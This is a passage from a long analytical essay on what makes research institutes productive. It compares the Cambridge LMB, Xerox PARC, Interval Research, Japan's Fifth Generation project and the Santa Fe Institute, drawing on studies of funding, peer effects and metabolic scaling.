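The first three of these predate the 1962 building, and Sanger did the insulin work in the biochemistry department, outside Perutz's unit. They can't be credited to the building or the governing board. Most of the later ones are clearly breakthroughs, since biologists everywhere use the methods. Drug companies, for instance, make many medicines from monoclonal antibodies.

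The deletion test gives mixed results. Watson and Crick had rivals in Linus Pauling and the scientists at King's College London whose X-ray data they used, so someone else would probably have found the double helix within a few years. Harvard scientists published a different way of sequencing DNA in the same year that Sanger published his, and scientists at Yale and in Israel shared the Nobel Prize for work on the ribosome. The LMB probably made more difference where the work was slow and unfashionable. Its scientists produced their first mutant of the worm *C. elegans* in 1967 and did not finish mapping its whole nervous system until 1986. Few other laboratories would have waited that long, and the worm is now one of the standard animals used in biological research.

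### A management model, or a free hand

In 2024 Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig published an account of the laboratory in *Nature*, based on its archive and on interviews with senior scientists inside and outside it. They credit its success to a coherent way of managing science. According to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), they found that the laboratory reviews projects every five years and may end them, judges a team partly by whether others in the building take up its tools, and sets no strict publication targets for a permanent post. *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, reports that managers give priority to equipment requests that overlap between groups, which gives groups a reason to plan together.

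These details are useful, but the claim about causes goes too far. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024) quotes the *Nature* article on the laboratory's discoveries: "None of these discoveries was serendipitous". But Perutz described a unit that grew by accident, and Pelham writes that some of the greatest discoveries come from unexpected angles. Gebel and his colleagues also studied only one laboratory, and a famous one, which risks the bias that Denrell described. The five-year reviews are also hard to interpret. The haemoglobin project would have faced four of them before it produced a structure, so much depends on what reviewers accept as progress.

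### Comparing many laboratories

J. Rogers Hollingsworth, an American historian, compared research organizations that had made major biomedical discoveries with others that had high reputations but had rarely made them. Over more than a decade, he and his colleagues conducted case studies in about 200 organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) counts a discovery as major if it won one of several leading prizes or came close, for example by drawing ten Nobel nominations over three years. It credits every organization where scientists did part of the work.

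Only six organizations had large numbers of major discoveries, and the small Rockefeller University in New York had the most. The six include the University of Cambridge but not the LMB. Hollingsworth found that the successful organizations could hire and change direction without outside approval. Their scientists came from a moderate range of fields and met often, over meals as well as in seminars. Their leaders could see where science was heading and criticize people without discouraging them. Strong departments, central control of budgets and research programmes, and too wide a range of fields hindered discovery. These problems were worse in very large organizations, which rarely made major discoveries.

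Rockefeller had no departments. When the head of a laboratory left, the laboratory usually closed, which freed money and space for a new subject. For many years Rockefeller let go 20 to 25 young scientists for each one it promoted to a permanent post. Much of this was also true of the LMB, but Rockefeller was far more selective about whom it kept.

The researchers already knew which organizations had succeeded when they judged leadership and atmosphere, which weakens the study. A director whose staff won five Nobel Prizes can easily seem visionary. "Moderate" diversity is also hard to test, since Hollingsworth defines too much diversity as the amount at which scientists can no longer communicate. Rockefeller also had an unusual supply of recruits. Senior American professors would not join a new institute, so its first director hired immigrants, several of them Jewish at a time of strong anti-Semitism.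 Like Perutz in 1947, some of them might have achieved far less elsewhere because nobody else would have given them a laboratory. That advantage came from other employers' prejudices and caution, so a later founder can't reproduce it by copying Rockefeller's structure.

Size is a further difficulty, because two of the six, the University of Cambridge and Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, are not small. Hollingsworth's own explanation is that large organizations tend to acquire departments and rules. If so, a large institute might do just as well by avoiding them, and a small one would do badly if it had them. He has nevertheless recommended that the United States create more than two dozen small institutes beside its universities but independent of them, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico.

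### Paying scientists for longer

Perutz thought that several of the LMB's later successes would have been impossible on short grants. The best test of that idea comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds outstanding biomedical scientists at their own universities. The funding is long-term and flexible, and HHMI tolerates early failure. Most of these scientists' colleagues depend on grants from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), which have shorter review cycles, specify the expected results in advance and are hard to renew after a failure.

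Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work to 2006. For comparison they used NIH-funded scientists with similar records. Slate reports that these had all won prestigious early-career awards, such as Pew and Searle scholarships. The economists gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices, and then compared how much each group had changed:

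Effect = (H₂ − H₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

H₁ and H₂ are the output of the HHMI scientists before and after their appointment, and C₁ and C₂ are the output of the comparison group in the same periods. The subtraction removes any constant difference in output between the two groups, and any rise that both groups shared as careers advanced.

HHMI scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also moved into new lines of research more often, as one would expect if the funding had made them less afraid of failing.

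Some of the difference remaining after the subtraction could reflect good forecasting, because HHMI tries to pick people whose best work is about to come, and its reviewers may have seen promise that did not yet show in publications. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and a lot of money, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length of the funding. The scientists were already among the best biologists in the country, and ordinary scientists might use the same freedom less well or work less hard.

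### Whether good neighbours help

Neither study isolates the effect of having able people nearby, which is what founders usually mean by concentrating talent. Waldinger comes much closer by studying the scientists who kept their posts in Germany after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents under a law of April 7, 1933. Some departments lost many of their best people within a short time, and others lost nobody.

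Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used records from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists who stayed in departments badly hit by Nazi dismissals with those in departments that had lost nobody. Those in the badly hit departments did not fall behind. The tendency of good scientists to gather in good departments does little to distort the comparison, because the Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss by how useful they were to colleagues.

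This counts against the idea that proximity is enough, because some of the people dismissed were among the best scientists in the world and their loss should have been easy to see. A founder who puts excellent established scientists in neighbouring offices but leaves each to work on a separate problem should probably not expect them to achieve much more than before.

But the test doesn't cover several of the benefits of a good institute. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, who did not yet have their own network elsewhere. It also found that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. So good colleagues do help, at least when they work on something together. The dismissals also left laboratories and workshops standing, so they can't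 be used to measure the value of shared equipment. And breaking up a department doesn't undo all the effects of creating one, because scientists kept what they had already learned from colleagues who left.

The LMB's history fits these exceptions rather well. Crick was a doctoral student and Watson a visiting postdoctoral researcher when they worked out the structure of DNA, and they were collaborators as well as neighbours. Georges Köhler was a postdoctoral researcher when he and César Milstein invented monoclonal antibodies. Janelia's *Models of Inspiration* notes that 12 HHMI investigators had done postdoctoral work at the LMB, far more than at any other foreign institution. HHMI may have favoured people who had trained at famous laboratories, but the pattern is what we would expect if a good laboratory mainly helped the young.

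Chandra and Xu found a large institutional effect, which seems to contradict Waldinger, but both results could be right. Chandra and Xu studied modern biologists who moved, and so changed their equipment, students and collaborators as well as their neighbours. Waldinger studied scientists who stayed where they were and lost only colleagues.

### Size, closeness and length of funding

The case for keeping an institute small is the weakest of the three. Hollingsworth's large organizations did badly, but he blames their departments and rules. Chandra and Xu found that scientists gain no more from moving to a larger research cluster than to a smaller one, and according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of their work, Israel's Weizmann Institute matches the leading American institutions in output per head. These findings suggest that an institute doesn't need to be large, but they don't prove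 that it should be small. The LMB has grown to around 55 groups. Its prizes since the 2013 move are all for older work, so we can't use them to judge whether growth has done any harm.

Working near each other probably helps scientists when it leads to joint work or puts students beside good scientists, and does little otherwise. The LMB's shared instruments and canteen therefore look sensible, although none of these studies tested them directly. Small groups may also help by encouraging joint work, because a scientist with one assistant has to look outside the group for help sooner than one with twenty.

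The best evidence is for long-term funding that tolerates failure, even after allowing for HHMI's skill in choosing people. But HHMI's scientists received that funding at their own universities, so a funder who wants only to free good scientists from short grants doesn't need to build an institute. An institute's extra cost has to be justified in some other way. At the LMB, the best candidates are the workshops, which made instruments nobody could buy, and the collaborations between people who would otherwise have worked in different departments.

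## Xerox PARC, Interval Research and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1970 to 2000

Xerox, which had grown rich on office copiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. Like the Cambridge laboratory, PARC built much of its own equipment, including the personal computers its researchers used in the 1970s. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. In 1992 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for Interval Research, a private laboratory modelled on PARC. All three had able people, a generous budget and the promise of about ten years' work, but only PARC changed how most people use computers.

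### Building an office and working in it

In 1969 Xerox bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for nearly a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, argued that Xerox now needed a computing laboratory. The chairman announced that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), neither he nor his speechwriter had a definite meaning for the phrase. The laboratory's recruits had to decide what it meant, and many settled on the office of the future, where people would write, file, send and print documents by computer.

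George Pake, the physicist who ran the centre, hired Robert Taylor to help him find computer scientists. Taylor had directed the computing office of ARPA, the American military's research agency, where he funded much of the best computer research of the 1960s. He lured promising young people from the projects ARPA had paid for, according to IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World*. Nine of PARC's first 20 or so employees came from a single failed company and had already worked together. IEEE Spectrum's 1985 account puts close to half of the world's top 100 computer scientists at PARC in the mid-1970s, but does not identify who ranked them. Even if that is an exaggeration, selection must explain a good part of PARC's later results. But until the late 1970s these people had few other places to do such work, so E in the formula for net contribution was probably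 low.

Managers did not assign projects. Anyone who wanted to build something had to persuade colleagues to help, which the researchers called "Tom Sawyering". Taylor held informal meetings in a room full of beanbag chairs, where staff presented new ideas and, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*, sometimes got brutal criticism.

In *Personal Distributed Computing*, Lampson (1988) sets out the principles that he and PARC's other designers followed. They began work on a new kind of system five to ten years before a company could sell it at a reasonable price, and relied on electronics getting cheaper in the meantime. The Alto, their personal computer, would have cost $40,000 in 1974. Ten years later, a machine with four times the memory but half the display cost about $3,500. The designers used their own systems for their daily work. Alan Kay, who led a group at PARC, recalled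 that the founders had sworn to engineer every system for 100 users.

The Alto began in September 1972, when Lampson and Chuck Thacker offered to build Kay a computer with $250,000 from Kay's budget. A Xerox executive insisted that such a machine would take 18 months, but Thacker and Ed McCreight started in November and the first Alto ran on April 1, 1973. Each Alto served one person, while most computers then served many at once. Its screen could show a full page of text and pictures. By the end of 1976, about 200 Altos were in daily use.

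The Ethernet network connected PARC's Alto computers. Each computer waited until a shared cable was clear, then sent its message in a packet marked with the recipient's address. If two packets collided, both machines waited a random time and tried again. Gary Starkweather had the idea for the laser printer at Xerox's laboratory in New York State, where one executive thought nobody would listen to him. By 1973 his printer at PARC was producing pages that Altos sent over Ethernet. He might have built the printer in New York, but he would have had no Altos there to print from, so this is a fairly clear case of a researcher benefiting from new colleagues' work.

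Other researchers then used these tools to work faster. Lynn Conway and Carver Mead developed a simpler way to design computer chips. Conway used Altos, laser printers and the network to write up the method and circulate it before anyone had really tested it. By 1985 more than 100 universities were teaching it.

Bell Labs could draw problems from the telephone network, while PARC's researchers to some extent made their own by working in the office they were inventing. They wrote papers and sent messages all day, so they quickly noticed a bad text editor. They did less well with problems they didn't have themselves. Lampson admits that they overlooked spreadsheets, probably because hardly anyone in a research laboratory needed one, and had little success with databases for a similar reason. They also put up with things that other people would not. Most programmers at PARC liked a system of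 commands that required pressing several keys at once, but when their colleague Larry Tesler tried it on a newly hired secretary, she had a lot of trouble. Apparently nobody had run such a test before.

Many of PARC's ideas came from elsewhere. Doug Engelbart had already built the mouse, and in 1968 he demonstrated a working electronic office on equipment too expensive for ordinary use. Ethernet drew heavily on a radio network in Hawaii. Apple was selling small computers before Xerox sold any. Someone would surely have combined a graphical screen, a network and a good printer eventually, but PARC did so years before it made commercial sense, and hundreds of people learned from using the result.

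### Discovering and profiting

Critics of PARC usually mean that Xerox failed to profit from its discoveries, not that PARC failed to discover anything. Failing to profit matters to shareholders and can affect an institute's survival, but it doesn't lower the net contribution if another company sells the idea instead, because the gain to that company's customers still counts in G.

Xerox began selling a fast laser printer in 1977, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the profits repaid the first decade's investment in PARC with interest.

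Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, explain why the printer suited Xerox better than the computers did. Xerox had leased its first successful copier for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each further copy. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 a day. Over 20 working days, one machine therefore brought in

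$95 + (40,000 − 2,000) × $0.04 = $1,615

a month, when it had cost roughly $2,000 to make. After a decade of this, managers looked for products that would push more pages through big machines, and a fast laser printer did exactly that.

Until 1976 Xerox had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products, whereas Bell Labs had its own development engineers and Western Electric's factories. The computer maker Xerox had bought could not do this work either. According to *Fumbling the Future*, a history of the episode, that company's executives openly scorned research, and Xerox shut the business in 1975. A year later Xerox turned down a proposal to mass-produce the Alto.

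In 1981 Xerox released the Star, an office computer with a graphical screen, for $16,995. A system for three users, with network and printer, cost over $100,000. David Liddle, who led the Star's development, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Liddle* (2020) that Xerox spent a couple of thousand dollars to enter an order, because its sales organization was built for large, expensive machines. Apple, whose co-founder Steve Jobs had toured PARC in 1979, later sold similar computers for much less.

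Many researchers left to sell the technology themselves. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, founded 3Com and licensed the Ethernet patents from Xerox for $1,000. Xerox agreed because it wanted other manufacturers to adopt Ethernet so that their computers would work with its printers. Two more researchers founded Adobe to sell software that describes pages to a printer. They had spent a year arguing with a Xerox executive who could not see how Xerox would make money by giving the technology away. In June 2000, shortly after the peak of the internet boom, investors valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at over $15 billion and Xerox at about $13 billion.

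Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox spin-offs prospered only after they stopped selling complete systems through their own sales forces, as Xerox did. Liddle's start-up, Metaphor, kept selling that way, and IBM bought it for less than investors had put in. Liddle disputes the explanation on the grounds that Metaphor had no standard hardware or software to build on at the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose six of 35 companies to show a range of results and knew how each had turned out.

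Liddle is more forgiving of Xerox than most commentators, although he left when it refused to go further into computing. IBM, Kodak and Japanese companies were attacking its copier business, and he now thinks its managers were probably right to concentrate on defending it. Even $100 million in computer sales would have made little difference to a company with revenues of $2.5 billion in 1972.

### Interval Research

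In 1992 Allen called Liddle to propose a laboratory like PARC, but one that would start new companies instead of relying on one large company to sell its results. This should have been an improvement if PARC's only weakness had been its parent company.

Accounts of Interval's funding conflict. Salon's *Money for nothing* (2000) says that Allen spent $100 million over eight years. In the message *Interval Research* (2000), Rowledge, a former employee, recalls Liddle explaining that Allen's $100 million guaranteed the company's loans, and puts spending at about $40 million a year. At that rate, eight years would have cost over $300 million, which seems more plausible given the number of staff. Tech Monitor reported that Allen had promised to support 100 researchers for ten years and that Interval had about 70 employees in 1999.

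Interval's researchers could experiment without aiming for an immediate product, and they worked in great secrecy. Their best-known company, Purple Moon, made computer games for girls. It went bankrupt and ended up owned by the toy maker Mattel. Another company, which made web publishing software, also failed. An Interval project in computational genetics moved to Stanford University. Stanford News' *Stanford, Interval announce new "reverse spin-off" from industry* presents the move as an unusual transfer from a company to a university.

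On April 21, 2000, Allen closed the laboratory. Markoff (2000) reported in *A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down* that 30 of the last 50 employees would get offers from a smaller group working on broadband. Liddle had left some months earlier. Allen's interests had moved to cable television, where he spent more than $11 billion on three companies in about a year, so Interval's cost can hardly have forced him to close it. Liddle concedes that Interval did not earn back its costs but says this is normal for research. Rowledge likewise thought it unsurprising that most of the start-ups failed.

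Interval failed to make a profit, by its director's own account, but its research record is harder to judge. *Forward-thinking Investments*, on Allen's own website, credits it with seven start-ups, 300 patents, and precursors of the QR code and the iPad. Secrecy made others less likely to build on this work. Techdirt's *The Story Behind Interval* adds that few former staff talked about their work, partly because of the terms on which they left. Some good research may have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that Interval produced anything comparable to Ethernet.

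### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's project began with a much more definite technical plan. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his description from ten years earlier of the project's goals, which were to build hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade and to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the Japanese computer manufacturers set up a central institute, ICOT, and competing companies lent it engineers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that the project involved about 100 young engineers and ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) from 1982 to 1992.

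ICOT committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can then infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. A large program involves many possible inferences, and ICOT wanted to try them at the same time on many processors. Its engineers first built special machines that made one inference after another, then machines that made many in parallel. They worked in planned stages, much as later goal-driven teams work to milestones.

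The special hardware was the weakest part of the plan, because ordinary processors kept improving. At the rate Odlyzko assumed, ordinary chips would become more than six times as fast during the four years it took to develop a special machine, which would then have to beat them. PARC's Alto was also ahead of its time, but it was a general-purpose computer and became more practical as parts got cheaper, while the same trend made ICOT's machines less attractive each year. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* reports that ICOT moved its programming language to standard computers in a follow-on project from 1993.

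Foreign researchers assessed the project at a workshop in 1992. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, found that most praised the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the economic impact so far was probably close to zero, but argued that basic research should not be judged that way. He credited ICOT with showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software, and with large gains in speed from parallel computing.

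Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) go further in defending the project. In *Japan's technology policy*, they argue that the government never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive and was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world. This fits the hope of raising Japan's scientific reputation and the fact that ICOT gave its software away, but it fits less well with the promise of systems for the next decade's main applications. ICOT built the parallel machines it had planned, but hardly anyone outside the project came to depend on them, so they were not a breakthrough in the sense used here.

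The stronger defence is that ICOT trained people. Tick, who worked there for a year, describes engineers from rival companies sharing ideas with each other, with universities and with foreign visitors, which was rare in Japanese companies in the early 1980s. An unusually large number of the engineers earned doctorates, and several became professors. Some left employers who had expected to keep them for life. Tick calls his own views unsubstantiated, and he can't say how many of the engineers would have done as well anyway. But if he is right, G includes the benefit of this training, which a list of ICOT's machines would leave out. He wanted Japan to follow the project with a permanent institute of computer science, which could train people in the same way without having to deliver advanced machines by a deadline.

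### Why the results differed

| | PARC's computer scientists | Interval | ICOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A copier company | One investor | Mainly the Japanese government |
| Aim | The office of the future, by any method | Technology for new companies | Parallel computers for logic programs |
| How results spread | Prototypes, visitors, departing staff, one very profitable product | Start-ups, patents and licences | Publications, free software, engineers returning to their companies |
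| What happened in the end | Many leading researchers left between 1980 and 1984 | Closed after eight years | Closed in 1995, after a follow-on project |

Money and time can't explain why PARC did so much better than Interval and ICOT. Kay remembered Xerox offering ten years of funding with no conditions, Interval got eight of the ten years it was promised, and ICOT got more than the ten it had planned. Gathering clever people isn't enough to explain the difference either, unless PARC's were far better than those at the other two.

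PARC probably benefited from two features: a common aim that left researchers free to change their methods, and their daily dependence on what they built. A competing PARC group spent years working on a system that divided office tasks among a cluster of small computers, then dropped it when Altos spread through the building. ICOT could not have abandoned logic programming so easily, because that was what the government and the companies had agreed to support. Too little is known about daily work at Interval to say whether it lacked either feature.

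But the three laboratories also differed in their leaders, their countries and the decade in which they started, and three cases are too few to separate these influences. PARC began when the main ideas for personal computing already existed and the hardware was about to become cheap. By 1992 large companies and start-ups everywhere were working on personal computers, so even a second PARC might have had far fewer chances to be first. Interval had Liddle from PARC but not Taylor, and it is unclear how much Taylor's absence mattered. ICOT may have taken on too hard a problem. Lampson reports that PARC's researchers spent ten years trying to apply artificial intelligence to office systems and never produced anything useful enough to justify its size and slowness.

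## The Santa Fe Institute, 1984 to the present: few residents, many visitors

The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico depends mostly on scientists who work elsewhere, whereas Bell Labs, the Cambridge laboratory and PARC depended on scientists who came to the same building every day. Its visitors study complex systems, which are large collections of different parts whose interactions produce patterns that nobody could predict from the parts alone. A stock market, for example, can crash although no trader wants it to.

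### The university the founders could not afford

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, spent his career at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory near Santa Fe. In the early 1980s he sat on a White House science advisory council and saw eminent specialists struggle with broad problems. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001) reports that Cowan blamed the habit of choosing idealized problems because they are easier to solve. In 1982 Cowan began weekly discussions with senior colleagues about a new kind of institute.

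David Pines, a physicist who joined the founders in 1983, thinks later accounts exaggerate their unhappiness with universities. He told German, in *Conception to birth*, that they only thought universities were bad at helping new fields grow. For example, a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask either a physics or a biology department for money. The new institute would therefore have no departments.

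The founders agreed on this long before they agreed on what to study. Li Vigni, in *Complexity sciences*, found that some wanted to study artificial intelligence, others cognitive science or biology, and that they shared only a belief in computers and in mixing disciplines. Wolfram, in *My Part in an Origin Story*, recalls asking at a 1984 workshop what the point of the discussion was. Cowan in effect asked him what he thought they should do. Several speakers at the founding workshops described how simple parts produced complicated behaviour, and the founders chose that as their subject. According to Dillon, they left "complexity" vague on purpose so that many kinds of science would fit. They were most interested in complex adaptive systems, whose parts or rules change through learning or evolution. In Edge's *PLECTICS*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, another founder, gives examples including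 immune systems, languages and markets.

The institute's founders wanted a small university with famous professors and its own doctoral students, and Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. The budget for 1985 was $83,000. Pines told German that they formally gave up the original plan only after 1991, when they clearly had no hope of paying for it. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, adds that they had imagined a huge campus with laboratories for every discipline. They ended up with a small building in a residential area, where the neighbours and the local government opposed any hazardous equipment. So the institute has no laboratories and few residents largely because it was short of money, although other founders have since copied both features on purpose.

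### How the institute works

The figures below come mainly from the Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, its 2026 call for applicants.

| Part of the institute | Size | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Resident faculty | 10 | Full-time research in Santa Fe |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 21 | Up to three years on research they choose themselves |
| External faculty | More than 100 | Jobs elsewhere, with repeated stays in Santa Fe |
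| Visitors | About 1,000 a year | Workshops, talks and joint work |
| Spending | $17.0 million in 2024 | Mostly gifts, with some grants |

The best figure for the Santa Fe Institute's workshops is more than 30 scientific meetings a year. It is about ten years old and comes from the institute's *Sonnet and Ian McKinnon are generous and long-time supporters of SFI science*.

When Dillon visited in 2001, nobody had tenure and most residents stayed no more than a few years. Officemates had to work on different problems or be at different career stages. The institute looked for scientists with a strong reputation in one field and a real interest in other fields, and it tended not to invite back those who preferred to work alone. Selection must therefore account for much of what its members achieve, especially since most already have posts at good universities.

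No parent organization funds the institute, so its income varies widely from year to year. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show that it received $9.2 million in 2023 and spent $16.7 million. In 2024 it received $51.8 million, nine-tenths of it in donations. A large gift can sustain it through several years of low income, but it has to keep wealthy donors interested, which may have encouraged the grand claims that later caused it trouble.

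### Economics and the El Farol problem

In 1986 John Reed, head of Citicorp, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its heavy losses in Latin America. He agreed to pay for a workshop, and in 1987 ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists met for two weeks. Dillon reports that physicists challenged nearly every economist who spoke, objecting to their devotion to mathematical models and to equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Reed then gave $1 million over four years for a research programme under W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who became the institute's first resident fellow.

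Economic models usually assumed that people reason perfectly from what they know. In 1994 Arthur published an example in which this cannot work. El Farol, a bar down the road from the institute, had Irish music on Thursdays. Suppose 100 people like the music but the bar has only 60 seats. Each wants to go only if there is room. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

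Any forecast that they all share will be wrong. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty bar, everybody does. For a single evening there is a solution, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013). Each person goes with a probability of

60 / 100 = 0.6

People don't usually decide at random, so Arthur simulated people who learn by trial and error. He gave each of them a few simple rules for predicting attendance. Every week, each person used whichever of their rules had worked best lately and went if it predicted fewer than 60 people.

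Suppose that attendance over the last five weeks was 48, 70, 52, 71 and 50, and that one customer has two rules for predicting it. "The same as last week" was wrong by 18, 19 and 21 in the last three weeks. "The same as two weeks ago" was wrong by only 4, 1 and 2, so the customer trusts that rule. It predicts 71, so the customer stays at home. But if most of the others use the same rule, they stay at home too, and attendance falls far below 71. People then drop the rule, and the same happens to any rule that becomes popular, because its popularity makes its predictions wrong.

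In Arthur's simulations, attendance kept fluctuating around 60, although nobody was trying to fill the bar. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* later qualified this result, citing a proof that the average lies between half the population and the number of seats, here between 50 and 60.

Physicists turned the problem into a simpler one, the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those who choose the less popular one win. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that the mathematical results for that game also apply to Arthur's bar. Researchers were still developing the problem in 2026, when *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* appeared. It is much less clear whether this work improved anyone's understanding of real markets. Going to the bar is a little like buying a share,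 but *The Minority Game*, an introduction to the subject, warns that some of the assumptions about behaviour are doubtful for financial markets. El Farol explains why a forecast can fail once everybody believes it, but it does not answer Reed's question of how a bank could have seen a debt crisis coming.

### Horgan's criticism

By 1995 popular books were presenting the institute as the home of a new science of nature and society. It had six full-time researchers, a budget of $5 million, and a board chaired by David Liddle, who also ran Interval Research. That June, in the *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity*, Horgan (1995) asked whether the institute could deliver what its members had promised. John Holland, a computer scientist there, had said in a lecture that economies, immune systems, embryos and computer networks follow the same general principles, which point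 to ways of solving problems such as AIDS and trade imbalances, but Horgan found no such principles.

The article was damaging because much of the criticism came from people close to the institute. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found it, complained that researchers treated a simulation's resemblance to something in nature as an explanation. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". He meant only the attempt to create lifelike processes on computers, but later writers have often applied his phrase to the whole institute.

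Horgan's most useful argument is that similar statistical patterns need not have a common cause. The physicist Per Bak had shown that avalanches in a model sandpile follow a power law, meaning their frequency falls in a regular way as their size increases. Earthquakes and stock market swings follow a similar pattern, and Bak concluded that one theory must explain them all. Horgan replied that intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies may both follow a bell curve, yet nobody thinks they have a common cause. James Crutchfield, a physicist at the institute, agreed that a useful theory needs a mechanism as well as statistics.

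Crutchfield had also helped test another of the institute's best-known ideas, that systems process information best at "the edge of chaos", the boundary between order and randomness. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist there, could not confirm it. Although this was a setback for the theory, it reflected rather well on the institute that its own researchers had tested it.

Its members answered Horgan in different ways. Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. Mitchell said she did not even know what a unified theory would mean. Ellen Goldberg, who became president soon afterwards, told Dillon many of the accusations were wrong, but that she had seen scientists do some "hand-waving" when journalists asked them for details. She emphasized rigorous work more and had researchers write their own grant applications, which senior members had previously written for them.

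Li Vigni, who had access to the institute's archives, says its boards officially gave up the search for a general theory after the article and removed some people. Researchers turned to narrower theories that might still apply in several fields, on subjects such as animal metabolism, ageing and the growth of cities. If he is right, the institute conceded Horgan's main point within a year or so, whatever its members said in public. In *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, Horgan still doubts that better computers will lead to a unified theory, because they give scientists more and more ways to model the world and no reason to settle on one.

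### The three-quarter power law

The best-known of the narrower theories does have a mechanism. It concerns metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest in a given time. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that metabolic rate rises more slowly than body mass, roughly as

B ∝ M^(3/4)

where B is metabolic rate and M is mass. This was puzzling, because the obvious explanation gives a different number. Animals lose heat through their skin, and the surface of a body grows as the 2/3 power of its volume, so one would expect an exponent of 2/3.

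Geoffrey West was a particle physicist at Los Alamos, and James Brown and Brian Enquist were ecologists at the University of New Mexico. In 1997 they proposed in *Science* that the exponent comes from the shape of the network of blood vessels. They assumed that the network reaches every part of the body, that the smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every mammal, and that evolution has minimized the energy the heart needs to pump blood.

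In outline, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Each vessel splits into n smaller ones, and this happens N times between the main artery and the capillaries. The number of capillaries is therefore C = n^N. Each capillary delivers the same amount of oxygen, so B is proportional to C.
2. For the network to fill a three-dimensional body, each branch must be n^(−1/3) times as long as the vessel it came from.
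3. If the branches had a larger or smaller total cross-section than the vessel they came from, part of each pulse of blood would bounce back towards the heart and waste energy. Each branch must therefore have 1/n of that vessel's cross-section.
4. Multiplying length by cross-section, the volume of a single vessel shrinks by a factor of n^(−4/3) at each split. Since capillaries have a fixed size, the volume of the main artery is proportional to n^(4N/3), or C^(4/3).
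5. All the branches at one level together hold less blood than the level before, by a factor of n^(−1/3), so in a large network the total volume of blood is roughly a fixed multiple of the main artery's volume. Blood is a constant share of body mass, so M is proportional to C^(4/3).

Turning the last result around gives C ∝ M^(3/4), and B follows C.

A 300-kilogram horse is 10,000 times as heavy as a 30-gram mouse. The theory predicts that the horse uses 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per gram. With an exponent of 2/3, it would use only about 464 times as much. The two predictions differ by a factor of more than two, so good measurements should distinguish between them.

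Studies have disagreed about whether metabolic rate scales with body mass to the power of 3/4 or 2/3. In 2001, Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz reanalysed older data on mammals and birds and found little reason to prefer 3/4 to 2/3. In 2003, Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammals, allowing for body temperature, digestion and shared ancestry, and found an exponent of 2/3. Van Savage, working with West, Brown and others, replied in 2004 that small species dominate such datasets. When they gave each range of sizes equal weight, the exponent was close to 3/4.

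In 2010, Tom Kolokotrones, Savage and two colleagues explained the long disagreement by showing that no single exponent fits mammals of all sizes. A power law should give a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, but they found that the data for mammals curve upwards. The exponent is lower among small animals and higher among large ones, so the answer depends on which animals a researcher includes.

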